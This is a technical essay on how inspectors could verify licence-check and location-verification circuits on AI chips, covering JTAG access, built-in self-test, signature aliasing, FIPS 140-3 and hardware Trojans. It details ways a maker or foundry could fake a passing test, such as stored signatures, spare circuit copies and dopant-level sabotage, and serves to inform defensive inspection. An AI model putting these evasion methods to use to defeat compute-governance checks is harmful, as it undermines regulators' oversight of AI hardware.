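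Selecting each block with its own instruction becomes unwieldy as the number of blocks grows. *IJTAG vs JTAG vs IEEE 1500* (2020), a tutorial from the test-tool vendor ASSET InterTech, describes this problem in both IEEE 1149.1 and IEEE 1500. IEEE 1687 (2014) replaces the long list of instructions with a network of switches. The standard defines how to reach "instruments", but not what they are. An instrument can be any small circuit on the chip that a tester might want to read or operate.

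Suppose a chip has eight blocks, each behind a one-bit switch, and the licence counter from the previous section is in the sixth. Its instrument is a nine-bit register that copies the counter's eight bits and the compute-enable line, E. With all the switches off, the path from TDI to TDO is eight bits long. The inspector shifts in a 1 for the sixth switch and 0s for the others. When these values take effect, the nine-bit register joins the path, making it 17 bits long. The next pass shifts out the register's nine bits.

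Switches can also sit behind other switches. If each of Petrie's 10,000 security blocks had such a register and a switch, with all the switches in one row, reaching one block would mean shifting 10,009 bits at a time. If the switches were instead in rows of ten, nested four levels deep, it would mean shifting 49 bits.

IEEE 1838 extends the port to stacked dies, which are separate pieces of silicon piled up in one package. One die connects to the outside, and each die passes the test signals to the next. If the governance circuit is on an upper die, the inspector depends on every die below it to pass the bits along unchanged.

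Anyone writing these standards into a rule should name the edition. IEEE moved the 2013 edition of 1149.1 to "inactive-reserved" status in March 2024, and the 2014 edition of 1687 has the same status. IEEE gives this status to standards that go ten years without revision, so it doesn't mean that engineers have rejected them. In June 2022, IEEE approved a project to revise 1149.1, and it still lists that project as active.

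### Does a listed block exist?

A list entry for a licence counter does not prove that the counter is on the chip, because the list is in a file. The chip in the example contains switches and a nine-bit register, and only the maker's description identifies them as a "licence counter". When the path grows from 8 bits to 17, the inspector learns only that opening the sixth switch adds nine flip-flops, or something that behaves like them. A designer could keep the register and leave out the subtraction logic, and every length and name would still match.

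The description can also come from someone who has never seen the finished chip. C. J. Clark, who chaired the working group for the 2013 edition, presented this as an advantage. In remarks published in EE Journal (2013), he said a block's supplier could document its test interface "just once, for all ICs" (integrated circuits). Every chip designer who bought a licence-check block would then pass on the same file, including one who had cut the wire from the block's output.

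Identity codes have the same weakness. Thirty-two flip-flops with fixed values can return any code, and so can a cheap microcontroller wired to the same contacts. IEEE chose a 16-bit part number to make it unlikely that the wrong chip, put on a board by mistake, would return the right number. If numbers are random, the chance is about one in 65,536. But deliberately copying the number works every time, and a per-chip number is no harder to copy once somebody has read it.

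These codes could plausibly expose re-marked chips. Re-marking changes the printing on the package but not the number in the silicon, which a buyer could look up in the maker's records. The codes fail against someone who can build or program a circuit to return a number of their choice, as a chip designer or a well-funded smuggler can. IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of the institute's American arm, therefore overstated the case when it wrote that the 2013 edition "can stop the counterfeiting of ICs". One of its examples was a Florida firm that had sold the US Defense Department more than $15 million worth of re-marked chips, a kind of fraud the codes could plausibly catch.

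### What the codes are still good for

Identity codes are quick to read, and an owner who wants to fake them has to do so on every chip. This makes them useful for taking inventory, especially if the inspector reads all of them. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has sold half and replaced them with decoys, each with a number copied from a different one of the remaining 5,000. Reading every chip would reveal 5,000 duplicates, while a random sample of 100 would contain a matching pair only about 39 per cent of the time. Checking the numbers against the maker's sales records would not expose the decoys, since all the numbers are genuine.

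The code also determines which tests to run, because the order of the scan cells may differ between versions of the same part.

Inconsistencies are the most valuable thing an inspector can find this way. IEEE requires every test register to have a fixed length, which the inspector can measure by shifting in a recognisable pattern and counting the ticks until it comes out. If the maker's file gives the boundary register 1,200 cells and the pattern takes 1,203 ticks, either the file or the chip is wrong. The inspector can also try instruction codes that the file doesn't mention. A code that selects a register longer than one bit may lead to test circuits that the maker didn't declare. An eight-bit instruction register has only 256 codes to try, but some private ones can damage a chip on a board. The inspector should therefore first get the list of hazardous codes that IEEE requires the maker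 to provide.

A mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match, because a careful cheat will have made sure that all the lengths agree. An honest maker's file may contain an error, but the maker can explain and correct it.

### The port on AI hardware

Makers publish different details about JTAG, even for products used in the same servers. Server cards plug into a PCI Express slot, whose connector reserves positions for JTAG. NVIDIA's manual for a BlueField network controller card lists four of these positions as not connected, while its *PCI Express Pins Description*, for another card, labels them as JTAG and includes a reset pin.

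Makers of reconfigurable chips are more open about the JTAG port, since customers may use it to load their own designs. AMD's *JTAG Controller Interface Pins* (2026) documents the port's four mandatory pins on Versal chips, which combine processors with reconfigurable logic, and notes that the port has no reset pin.

These documents don't show how much access an inspector could get to an Nvidia H100 or a Google TPU. The inspector would have to find out whether any contact on the board connects to the JTAG port, and whether the instructions that reach the governance circuit still work after the chip is sold.

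An inspector should connect to the chip's own JTAG pins wherever possible, because other components on the board could interfere with the signals. The *VCU1525 Acceleration Platform User Guide* (2017) describes an accelerator card, built around a reconfigurable chip, on which JTAG signals can arrive by USB, through the PCI Express connector or from a small management controller on the board. That controller selects which of the three reaches the chip. On a card like this, an owner who could rewrite the controller's firmware could block the inspector's connection. If a card sent all the test signals through such a controller, the firmware could supply the expected identity code itself.

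## Built-in self-test: a chip that examines itself

Even with a clean connection to the JTAG pins, an inspector has to move all the test data through one wire in each direction. The imaginary chip with 10 billion gates would have about 500 million scan cells. Loading them once at 20 million ticks a second takes 25 seconds, so 10,000 patterns would take almost three days. Built-in self-test avoids most of this traffic, because circuits on the chip generate the patterns and compress the responses.

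Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, in *Keyed Logic BIST for Trojan Detection in SoC*, date built-in self-test to the 1980s, when testing from outside was becoming too complex. The patterns that ATPG software writes may take up several gigabits for a design with a few million gates, so designers build a small pattern generator into the chip instead of storing them. The generator's patterns, however, do not target particular defects.

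### From a starting value to a signature

The generator is usually a linear-feedback shift register (LFSR), a row of flip-flops whose bits move one place along at every clock tick, while the exclusive-or of some of the bits enters at the start. Suppose a four-bit register shifts right, and its new left-hand bit is the exclusive-or of the two right-hand bits. Starting from 1001, it goes to 1100, 0110, 1011, 0101 and so on, returning to 1001 after 15 ticks.

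With the right feedback points, an n-bit register passes through 2ⁿ − 1 values before it repeats. It skips only the value of all 0s, which would produce only more 0s. The sequence looks random, but the starting value determines all of it, so the designer can work out the expected responses in advance.

A logic self-test then runs as follows:

1. A controller on the chip loads a stored starting value into the generator and clears the signature register.
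2. The generator fills the scan chains, and the flip-flops capture the responses as in any scan test.
3. The responses shift out into the signature register, which folds them into the value it already holds.
4. After a fixed number of patterns, the controller stops the generator. A small circuit compares the signature with the expected one, which the manufacturer has stored in memory or built into the wiring.

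Tahoori (2010), in *Testing Digital Systems II*, gives an example with 25 scan chains of 200 cells each. Each pattern takes 200 ticks of shifting and one tick of normal operation, and produces 5,000 response bits. Ten thousand patterns take about two million ticks, or a fiftieth of a second at 100 megahertz, and the signature register reduces their 50 million response bits to 25.

This works only if a healthy chip gives the same responses every time. One unpredictable bit would spoil the signature, so designers disconnect anything unpredictable during the test. Dubrova and colleagues describe how Intel did this in its Ivy Bridge processors, where the random number generator tests itself at every power-up. The test replaces the physical noise source with a 32-bit LFSR and compresses the output in a 32-bit register.

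A location-verification key store raises the same difficulty, because every chip holds a different private key and would give a different signature. The designer would probably have to substitute a fixed dummy key during the test. A pass would then be evidence that the signing circuit works, but not that the chip still holds its own key.

### A signature by hand

The usual compressor is a multiple-input signature register (MISR). It shifts like the generator, but after each shift it also flips each bit where the incoming response has a 1.

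The table shows an example self-test of a four-bit licence counter whose gates subtract one. Each flip-flop has its own one-cell scan chain, so a whole pattern loads in one tick. The test uses five patterns. The generator starts at 1001, and the signature register, which has the same feedback, starts at 0000. Two columns show the healthy counter, and the others show counters with one of the four result lines stuck at 1.

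| Pattern | Healthy response | Register | Top line stuck at 1 | Register | Bottom line stuck at 1 | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 (9) | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1001 | 1001 |
| 1100 (12) | 1011 | 1111 | 1011 | 1111 | 1011 | 0111 |
| 0110 (6) | 0101 | 0010 | 1101 | 1010 | 0101 | 0110 |
| 1011 (11) | 1010 | 0011 | 1010 | 0111 | 1011 | 0000 |
| 0101 (5) | 0100 | **0101** | 1100 | **1111** | 0101 | **0101** |

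For example, the healthy register holds 1111 after the second pattern. The bits then move right, and the new left-hand bit is 1 exclusive-or 1, which is 0, giving 0111. The third response, 0101, flips the second and fourth bits, leaving 0010. After five patterns the healthy signature is 0101.

If the top line is stuck at 1, the counter can never fall below 8, so the licence never runs out. Two of the five responses are wrong, the signature comes out as 1111, and the chip correctly fails the test.

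If the bottom line is stuck at 1, the licence doesn't run out either. A counter at 8 goes to 7 and then stays there, because 6 comes out as 7. Three of the five responses are wrong, yet the signature is 0101, the same as for the healthy counter. The errors have cancelled inside the register, an effect called aliasing.

### How often a wrong response passes

The chance of such a cancellation is about 6.25 per cent. Five four-bit responses make 20 bits, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of responses. Whatever value the first four responses leave in the register, exactly one of the 16 possible fifth responses takes it to 0101. One set in 16, or 65,536 sets, therefore gives the right signature. One of these is the correct set, so 65,535 of the 1,048,575 wrong sets would pass.

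Tahoori gives the general formula for L responses of m bits each and a signature register of n bits:

P = (2^(mL−n) − 1) / (2^(mL) − 1)

For any test of realistic length this is practically 2⁻ⁿ. With the 32 bits of Intel's register, it is one in 4,294,967,296.

The formula gives a share of all possible wrong responses. To read it as the probability that a defective chip passes, one has to assume that the errors are random, so that every wrong set of responses is equally likely. Real defects don't behave like that. A stuck line causes the same errors in every run, and the test always uses the same starting value and the same number of patterns. The counter with the stuck bottom line would therefore pass a thousand self-tests out of a thousand. Of the eight ways in which one of the four result lines can be stuck, one escapes, which is twice the share that the formula suggests. (With so few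 cases, that could easily have been none or two.)

Tahoori also gives a more cautious bound for a register that takes in a single stream of bits. If the test is shorter than the register's cycle, the probability of aliasing is at most about one divided by the number of bits in the test. For a million-bit test, that is about one in a million, even with a 32-bit register. If the test length is an exact multiple of the cycle, the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing.

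Engineers can avoid the assumption by simulating every modelled fault through to the final signature and listing the ones that escape detection. Tahoori warns that this can take an impractical amount of computation, because the software can no longer drop a fault as soon as the first wrong bit appears. That is a serious objection for a whole AI chip, but probably not for a governance circuit. Assuming four transistors per gate, one of Petrie's security blocks would have about 10,000 gates and roughly 20,000 stuck-at faults, which is a small job for a simulator. An inspector could reasonably demand that list.

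The other remedy is to read the register during the test as well as at the end. After the fourth pattern, the counter with the stuck bottom line shows 0000, while a healthy one shows 0011. Running two more patterns would also have exposed the fault. But anyone who knows the register's value before and after a pattern can work out the response to that pattern, in full in this small example. On a block that handles secret keys, the maker therefore has good reason to let only the final value be read.

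### Patterns that never come up

Aliasing hides errors that a test pattern has triggered, but more often no pattern triggers the defect at all. Licence counters are especially prone to this problem. The four-bit generator never produces 0000, so the self-test above never checks that a counter at zero stays at zero. A counter that wrapped from 0 to 15 would renew the licence and still pass, even if the test ran through all 15 patterns.

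Real generators are longer than four bits and can fill a short counter with 0s, but they would practically never fill a 64-bit one. To improve the odds, designers can add logic to the generator so that some bits are 0 more often than 1, a method Hsiao lists in *Testing Lecture 21*. If each counter bit comes from an AND gate fed by four generator bits, it is 1 only one time in 16, and all 64 bits are 0 in about one pattern out of 62. *Built-In Self Test*, a set of slides from Auburn University, describes inserting extra test points beside gates that are hard to reach.

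Designers have little reason to use these methods on a circuit as small as the licence counter, so a regulator would have to explicitly require either the methods or a few stored patterns that load 0 and 1 into the counter.

### Memory self-test

Memories need a different procedure, because they are millions of identical cells with very little logic. A controller beside the memory typically runs a march test. It writes 0 into every cell, then goes through the addresses in order, reading each 0 and replacing it with a 1. A second pass reads each 1 and replaces it with a 0, and then both passes are repeated in the opposite direction. This catches stuck cells and many cases in which writing to one cell disturbs another. The expected value is always known, so the controller can check each word as it reads it, without a signature or the risk of aliasing. A common version takes ten operations per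 word, so testing a memory of 16,384 words takes about 0.16 milliseconds at one gigahertz. If a usage meter kept its total in such a memory, passing the test would be evidence that the cells can hold the number. But the test would erase the total unless the controller saved it first, and it wouldn't exercise the logic that updates the total.

### Published questions with published answers

The signature in a logic self-test depends on the netlist, so two chips that compute the same function with different gates will generally have different signatures. An inspector without the netlist cannot tell which signature is right. Teaching slides from Technical University Tallinn distinguish this structural test, which relies on models of defects in the gates, from functional tests, which check whether the circuit does what it is supposed to do.

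Cryptographic circuits are well suited to functional testing because public standards define their outputs exactly. In a known-answer test, the tester supplies a published input and checks for the published output. For example, the standard for the AES cipher shows that the key 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f turns the block 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff into 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a, so every correct AES circuit must give that result. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes files of such values and lists the implementations that have passed testing.

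An inspector therefore doesn't need the designer's help to know the right answer. But a known-answer test can leave much of the circuit untested. AES looks up bytes in a table of 256 entries, and encrypting one block with a 128-bit key takes 200 lookups. If a chip had a single copy of the table, a one-block test would use about 139 different entries on average and miss a defect in any of the other 117. A structural test of the same circuit would try to check all 256 entries.

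A test of the licence check would need two known answers. The authority could sign a licence for zero hours, which the chip must accept, and publish a copy with one bit altered, which the chip must refuse. If the inspector tried only the valid licence, a broken circuit that accepted everything would pass. No answer can be published for a location-verification key, so the inspector would instead have the chip sign a random number and check the signature against the public key in the maker's records.

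### The regime that already does this

Governments have long required checks that a circuit or program performs cryptography correctly. FIPS 140-3 is the current US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which may be chips, blocks within chips or software. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a programme run jointly by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results and issues a certificate.

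Under the standard, the laboratory compares the module's outputs with reference values before certification. The finished product must then run its own known-answer test on each algorithm before first using it. If a test fails, the module must enter an error state and stop all cryptographic output. When the module generates a new key pair, it must also check that the private and public keys match.

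In August 2024 NIST added self-test requirements for three algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and in September 2025 it added them for the Ascon family of lightweight ciphers, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. The 2024 revision also dropped references to two alternatives to known-answer tests because they were impractical in most cases. In April 2025 NIST turned one requirement into a recommendation because of "some challenges testing all the rejection paths", the branches in which an algorithm discards a value. A regulator writing tests for a licence check would need to be stricter about testing refusals, because the circuit's purpose is to refuse.

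AI chips have already been through this process. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, from Corsec, the consultancy that guided Nvidia through the validation, announces certificate 5446 for the H100, at the second of the standard's four security levels. *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, from the certificate-tracking site sec-certs, lists the H100 as under test from 22 February 2024. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list from the testing laboratory atsec, dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and 5461 to 5 August. If certificates are numbered in order of issue, the H100's validation took almost two and a half years, and by then Nvidia was already selling the chip's successor. Nvidia's Vera module entered the review queue on 21 August 2026 and was still there in early November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). If a law required validation before export, the process would have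 to be faster or it would delay sales.

The atsec list also includes Qualcomm's Crypto Engine Core as its own hardware module, and NIST has specific guidance for cryptographic subsystems inside a larger chip. A regulator could plausibly certify a governance circuit the same way, separately from the processor around it.

The incentives would be different, though. A bank that buys a validated module wants it to stop when its cryptography fails, because otherwise data would be exposed. The owner of an AI chip would be happy for the licence check to fail, as long as the chip kept computing. An inspector of licence checks therefore could not rely, as FIPS 140-3 can, on makers and buyers who mostly want the self-test to work.

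### What an inspector gains and what it costs

For an inspector, the most obvious advantage of self-test is speed, since the test takes a fraction of a second. It also needs no factory test machine. If the maker has connected the self-test to the JTAG port, an inspector can start it and read the result with a laptop and a cheap adapter. Chips can also run self-tests in service, at every power-up or when someone suspects a fault, to catch parts that have worn out since leaving the factory. Makers of server processors already supply customers with signed tests of this kind.

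A chip maker is also more likely to permit built-in self-test than scan access, which can expose keys and trade secrets. The self-test compresses millions of bits into a 32-bit signature, which reveals very little about any one of them as long as the user can't freely vary the starting value or the number of patterns. An inspectorate that could not get scan access to a foreign company's chips might well get permission to run their self-tests.

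The drawback is that the chip being inspected produces its own test result. The generator, the signature register, the expected value and the comparison circuit are all on silicon that the designer laid out and the foundry manufactured. In the simplest arrangement, the inspector reads a single pass/fail bit, and anyone who left out the licence counter could wire that bit permanently to "pass".

Reading the signature and comparing it on a separate computer removes the need to trust the on-chip comparison, but not the rest of the self-test. The starting value never changes, so the correct signature is always the same 32 bits, and 32 flip-flops with fixed values can return it just as they can return an identity code. The answers to known-answer tests are even easier to store in advance because they are public. Dubrova and colleagues propose letting the user set the starting value after manufacture,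 so that whoever made the chip could not have built in the correct signature.

None of this matters much for accidental defects, which rarely produce the right signature. Passing a self-test with decent coverage of the governance circuit is good evidence that the circuit has not broken by accident. The test is therefore most useful for screening large numbers of chips. If connecting to each chip takes a minute, an inspector could test 10,000 chips in about 170 working hours and set aside any failures for a full scan test. Starting the tests over the data centre's network would be much quicker, but the results would then pass through the owner's software before reaching the inspector.

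## Whether a correct response proves the circuit is there

Suppose an inspector runs the self-test on a chip's licence check, reads a 32-bit signature through the JTAG port and finds that it matches the expected one. The inspector would like to report that the licence check is on the chip and works. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. According to the reference netlist, the licence check answers this test with this signature.
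2. The chip returned this signature.
3. Only the specified licence check would return it.
4. So the licence check is present and correct.

How strongly a matching signature shows that the circuit is there depends mostly on why it might be missing. Suppose that before the test, the inspector estimates that one chip in 100 lacks a working licence check. If the cause is accidental damage that leaves a random value in the signature register, a damaged chip has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching, so a match lowers the estimate to about one in 400 billion. If somebody left the circuit out and stored the right signature in its place, every such chip matches, and the estimate stays at one in 100.

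### Where the expected answer comes from

This reasoning depends on a trustworthy reference netlist. *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing* (Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues, 2018), a survey of tests for malicious changes to a circuit, assumes that the designer is trustworthy and only the foundry cheats. Under that assumption, a logic test needs only the expected responses, which software can compute from the netlist. Methods that compare a chip's power use or timing instead need a "golden" chip, a physical specimen known to be clean, and proving that a specimen is clean means taking it apart. For a governance circuit, though, inspectors can't assume an honest designer, so they would have to review the design first.

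The expected answer sometimes comes from a software model instead of a netlist. In *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip*, Mulhem, Ewert and colleagues (2024) compute it from a virtual prototype, a model that engineers write early in the design. A match with such a model is evidence about what the chip computes, but not about which gates compute it. If a law required several redundant counters and the model contained just one, a chip with one counter would still match.

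The response must also have come from the chip being tested and not from another component on the board. Connecting directly to the chip's JTAG pins largely ensures this.

### Answering without the circuit

The weakest premise is that only the specified circuit would give the right answer. Six test patterns catch every stuck-at fault in the small licence check with four counter bits and a *request* signal. But that circuit has 32 possible inputs, and the test doesn't check the other 26, so 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different functions would pass it. One of them lets a job run only if exactly one counter bit is 1, so the chip would refuse to work with three hours left. Most of these functions would be of no use to a cheat, but passing a test with 100 per cent fault coverage doesn't prove that the specified circuit is there.

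Testing all 32 inputs would leave only one function consistent with the responses. Even then, the chip need not contain the gates in the netlist, because a table of 32 stored bits computes the same function. The difference hardly matters for such a small circuit, since a complete table does everything the law requires, provided that it controls the chip. A table is a problem when it stores responses only for the inputs the inspector tests.

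A test path can also return the output of a substitute circuit. The designer could connect the test access to a spare copy of the licence check, while the copy that is supposed to stop the chip is broken or absent. A spare copy of one of Petrie's security blocks would take up about half a millionth of the chip. It would respond correctly to every test, including tests devised after the chip was made, because it is a working licence check.

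The crudest trick is a self-test that always reports a pass. The lack of failures might not expose it, because a regulator could wait years to see a failure even from a genuine test. If nine in ten chips leave the factory free of defects, and defects fall evenly across the transistors, a block of that size would be defective on about one chip in 20 million.

An inspector who can supply the expected signature can check more quickly by sometimes supplying a wrong one. A chip that always reports a pass will accept it. If the inspector tosses a coin in each of 20 tests to decide whether to send the right signature or a wrong one, a chip that can't tell them apart has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 verdicts right. This doesn't help against a chip that has stored the right signature.

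### A random number generator that passed its own test

All these tricks need extra circuitry or a rigged test, but the best-known counterexample needs neither. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) asked whether a foundry could sabotage a circuit without adding a transistor or moving a wire. They worked on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, partly because Intel had published a good deal about how the generator works and tests itself. The case matters for governance circuits because a chip that makes its own location-verification key needs random numbers that nobody can guess.

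The sabotage relies on doping, in which a foundry implants traces of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to make it p-type or n-type. The pattern of the two types makes a transistor work. An inverter, the gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has one transistor that connects the output to the supply voltage and a second that connects it to ground. If the foundry implants n-type dopant where the first transistor needs p-type, the output is permanently connected to the supply voltage. The opposite swap at one contact of the second transistor cuts that transistor off from ground. The inverter then always outputs 1, although its wiring is unchanged.

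Intel's generator produces each number by encrypting a 128-bit value, c, under a 128-bit AES key, K. Separate registers hold c and K. Random numbers from a physical noise source feed both registers, and their contents change as the generator runs. Someone trying to guess an output faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

In the 2014 extended version of their paper, Becker and colleagues describe how to shrink the number of values an attacker must try. They set all 128 flip-flops of K and 96 of the 128 flip-flops of c to constants. Each change alters only 4 of a flip-flop's 32 transistors, or 896 transistors for the whole Trojan. Because only 32 bits of c still vary, anyone who knows the constants has just 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values to try, which takes 43 seconds at a hundred million a second. If a chip derived its location key from one of these values, the saboteur could work out the key and answer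 for the chip from anywhere.

To an outsider the output still looks random, because AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that even inputs differing in a few bits give unrelated results. The altered generator passed every test in the NIST suite for random numbers. (It isn't undetectable, however. A generator with only 2³² possible outputs repeats itself, and a million outputs should contain roughly 116 matching pairs, while a healthy generator would practically never produce one. But an inspector has to think of looking for repeats, and a saboteur who left 64 bits free would push the first repeat out to about five billion outputs.)

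That left the power-up self-test, which replaces the noise source with a fixed stream of bits. It compresses the generator's last four outputs, 512 bits in total, into a 32-bit checksum and compares this with a value wired into the chip. The saboteur knows the stream and the correct checksum, so they only need to choose constants that produce the same checksum. There are 224 constant bits to choose, and about one in 2³² of the 2²²⁴ possible settings will match.

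The saboteur tries settings in a simulator until one passes the self-test. Becker and colleagues put the average at 2³¹ tries. If each try has an independent one-in-2³² chance, the average should be twice that, but the difference hardly matters, because 2³² tries take about 70 minutes at a million a second. The self-test still catches ordinary defects, so its failure rate doesn't reveal the sabotage. Engineers calculate aliasing for random errors, which would slip through about once in four billion cases, but a saboteur can search those cases in advance and pick one that slips through.

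The study consists of layouts and simulations based on Intel's published design and a freely available library of standard cells. Nobody carried out the attack on an Intel product. According to the conference slides, no "real" hardware Trojan had yet been found, and all the examples came from academia. A year later, Dubrova and colleagues overstated the result when they wrote of an attack on "Intel's Ivy Bridge processor".

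### How far the example carries over

The sabotage was easier than it would be on most of a chip because Intel had deliberately left scan chains and test ports out of the generator. They could undermine its security, but without them the altered circuit had to pass only the self-test. On an ordinary scan chain, the altered flip-flops would have been obvious because each is stuck at 0 or 1, and a stuck output on the chain corrupts even the simple 00110011 sequence that testers shift through first.

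The reason for keeping scan chains away from a random number generator also applies to a location-verification key store. Designers have the best reason to refuse access to the blocks that inspectors most need to look inside. Within days of the news, Metzger (2013) concluded in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, posted to a cryptography mailing list, that chip companies should let outsiders read the generator's raw output. That would expose a doctored noise source, but it would not expose this Trojan, which comes after the noise source, unless the outsiders could also feed the raw numbers through their own copy of the later stages and compare the results.

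The other feature was that the design and the test procedure were public. Becker and colleagues thought that getting this knowledge would probably be the limiting factor for a real saboteur. Much of it would be easy to get for a mandated circuit, because a regulator would have to publish at least the requirements and the foundry has the layout.

The doping change is also visible under an electron microscope, though Becker and colleagues expected it to escape the usual inspection with one. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, using a special chip that hid its design with the same doping trick. They removed the layers above the transistors and found that a scanning electron microscope could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. This method destroys the chip, and the inspector has to photograph the layer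 of contacts just above the transistors, which takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. An inspectorate could therefore find such a Trojan on a few sampled chips if it knew which block to examine, and for a small governance circuit it would know.

Other inexpensive alternatives look less promising. Comparing a chip's power consumption with that of a golden chip typically reveals a Trojan only if it makes up at least about a ten-thousandth of the design. The 896 transistors would make up about one 90-millionth of an 80-billion-transistor chip.

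Becker and colleagues' second example is worse for an inspector, because the altered circuit gives correct answers to everything. They changed the doping in two gates of an AES table-lookup circuit built in a style that hides the data from anyone measuring power consumption. For one combination of inputs, the altered part then used about 120 femtojoules instead of 68. In simulation, someone who knew about the change could recover the secret key from the power consumption, while several standard power attacks did no better than before. A key store sabotaged in this way would sign every random number correctly, so comparing outputs could not reveal the fault. An inspector therefore can't use the chip's answers to confirm that it meets the legal requirement that the key never leave the chip.

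### Choosing the question after the chip is made

The doctored generator passed because its self-test asks the same question every time and the saboteur knew the question before making the chip. Dubrova and colleagues proposed in 2014 to take that knowledge away. In their keyed self-test, the starting value of the pattern generator depends on a key that nobody chooses until the foundry has finished:

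1. The foundry makes the chip with an empty place for the key, in fuses or rewritable memory.
2. The user, or a trusted third party, picks a key of, say, 128 bits and writes it into the chip.
3. The same person simulates the netlist with this key, obtains the signature that a sound chip should give, and writes that in as well.
4. At each self-test the chip starts its generator from the key and compares its signature with the stored one.

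The four-bit licence counter from the section on self-test shows the effect. With its bottom result line stuck at 1, it gave the correct signature, 0101, when the generator started at 1001. When the generator starts at 0110, a healthy counter gives 1001 and the defective one gives 1110. Of the 15 possible starting values, 1001 is the only one for which the test misses this defect. A foundry that knew the starting value would be 1001 could put in the defect without being caught. If the checker picks the value at random afterwards, the foundry has a one in 15 chance of passing the test, and a second test from a different value is certain to catch the defect.

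Guessing the key is far harder on a real chip. Dubrova and colleagues calculate that the foundry would need 2¹²⁷ guesses on average to find a 128-bit key. The key need not stay secret after the chip is made, because the foundry can no longer alter the silicon. If the key leaks while the chip is away for repair, the user writes in a new key and signature, and may also discover that someone has swapped the chip.

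This works better for a bank that distrusts its supplier than for an inspector who distrusts the bank. The owner of an AI chip has the chip, and perhaps the key, for years. Once the key and the expected signature are stored, the test is as predictable as before. The chip also still does the comparison itself, and somebody could have rigged the result.

The follow-up, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015), deals with both problems. It adds a second method, in which a remote computer sends fresh starting parameters for each test and checks the signature the chip returns. In a variant, the remote computer also sends the expected signature, and the chip replies only "pass" or "not passed". The paper bases the choice between them on whether the device can send or receive data faster. The variant is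 plainly worse for an inspector because it gives the chip the expected signature. A chip rigged always to reply "pass" would not even need that signature, and would go undetected unless the inspector sometimes sent wrong ones.

Changing the starting value creates a risk for circuits that hold secrets, because someone who can choose it freely may learn more about the data inside from the signatures. Mulhem and colleagues therefore replace the signature register with a keyed hash, a cryptographic function that turns the responses and a secret key specific to the chip into a short value that is impractical to reverse. Their remote tester sends a starting value, the chip generates the patterns and applies them to the block, and the hash engine returns a 256-bit result. In their prototype, a small processor on a reconfigurable chip, the hash engine used about 7 per cent as many logic cells as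 the rest of the processor, though many chips already contain a hash engine.

The hash also makes it much harder to tune a Trojan until it passes. An ordinary signature register is so simple that a suitable last response can cancel any earlier errors. A good hash prevents this, and Mulhem and colleagues put the chance of a false match at one in 2¹²⁸. With a hash, Becker's saboteur could not have found matching constants by trial and error. But the hash engine processes whatever bits arrive at its input, so the hash would be just as valid if the bits came from a spare copy of the licence check.

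Dubrova and colleagues acknowledged limits to their methods. They noted that a keyed self-test may miss Trojans that weaken a circuit, for example by thinning a wire so that it fails under heavy load. In a related 2015 paper on networked devices, *Remotely Managed Logic Built-In Self-Test for Secure M2M Communications*, they claimed protection against "some types" of Trojan. In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, they left the search for attacks on these countermeasures to future work.

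### Why stored answers run out

The obvious attack on an unpredictable test is to store the answers to all possible questions. Whether that works depends on how many starting values the generator can take. The table assumes a 32-bit signature for each one:

| Length of starting value | Possible tests | Memory for all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 4 bytes |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 262 kilobytes |
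| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 74 billion gigabytes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ gigabytes |

A 32-bit starting value is too short for an AI chip. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory could hold a table of the correct signatures for every starting value more than four times over. If a self-test takes a fiftieth of a second, a thousand chips with the real circuit could compute all 4.3 billion signatures in a day. With 64 bits, 80 gigabytes would hold the signatures for only about one starting value in 900 million, and a chip that relied on them would almost certainly fail the first test.

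The proposal allows the 128-bit key to be longer than the generator's register, in which case the chip reduces the key to the register's length. If the register has 32 bits, as in Intel's design, there are only 2³² different tests, however long the key is. An inspectorate should therefore specify the register's length as well as the key's.

Published known answers have the same weakness, and NIST says that checking an AES implementation against its published values does not replace validation. For formal validation, NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) connects the cryptographic module to an external testing system. An inspector can do something similar with AES by picking a random key and a random block and computing the right answer on a laptop. Each key has 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, so a chip that stores 80 gigabytes of 16-byte answers, or five billion of them, has about a one in 10²⁹ chance of holding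 the right one.

Random questions also soon expose a stand-in that gets only some answers right. If it is wrong on a fraction w of the possible inputs, it answers q random questions correctly with probability (1 − w)^q. A stand-in that errs on a tenth of the inputs has less than a 1 per cent chance of answering 44 questions correctly. If it errs on a hundredth, it takes 459 questions to bring the chance below 1 per cent.

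Random inputs would still almost never load zero into a 64-bit licence counter, so the inspector has to do that deliberately, even though anyone trying to cheat will expect it. The random inputs and the few predictable ones therefore belong in the same test, in the same format and in random order, so that the chip can't easily detect which kind it has received.

### Something computes the function

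If the inspector uses a long, fresh starting value, deliberately tests zero and compares the results on their own computer, the chip cannot be returning stored answers, and a doctored block like Becker's would almost certainly fail. A correct response then shows only that something on the chip computed the right function on the tested inputs.

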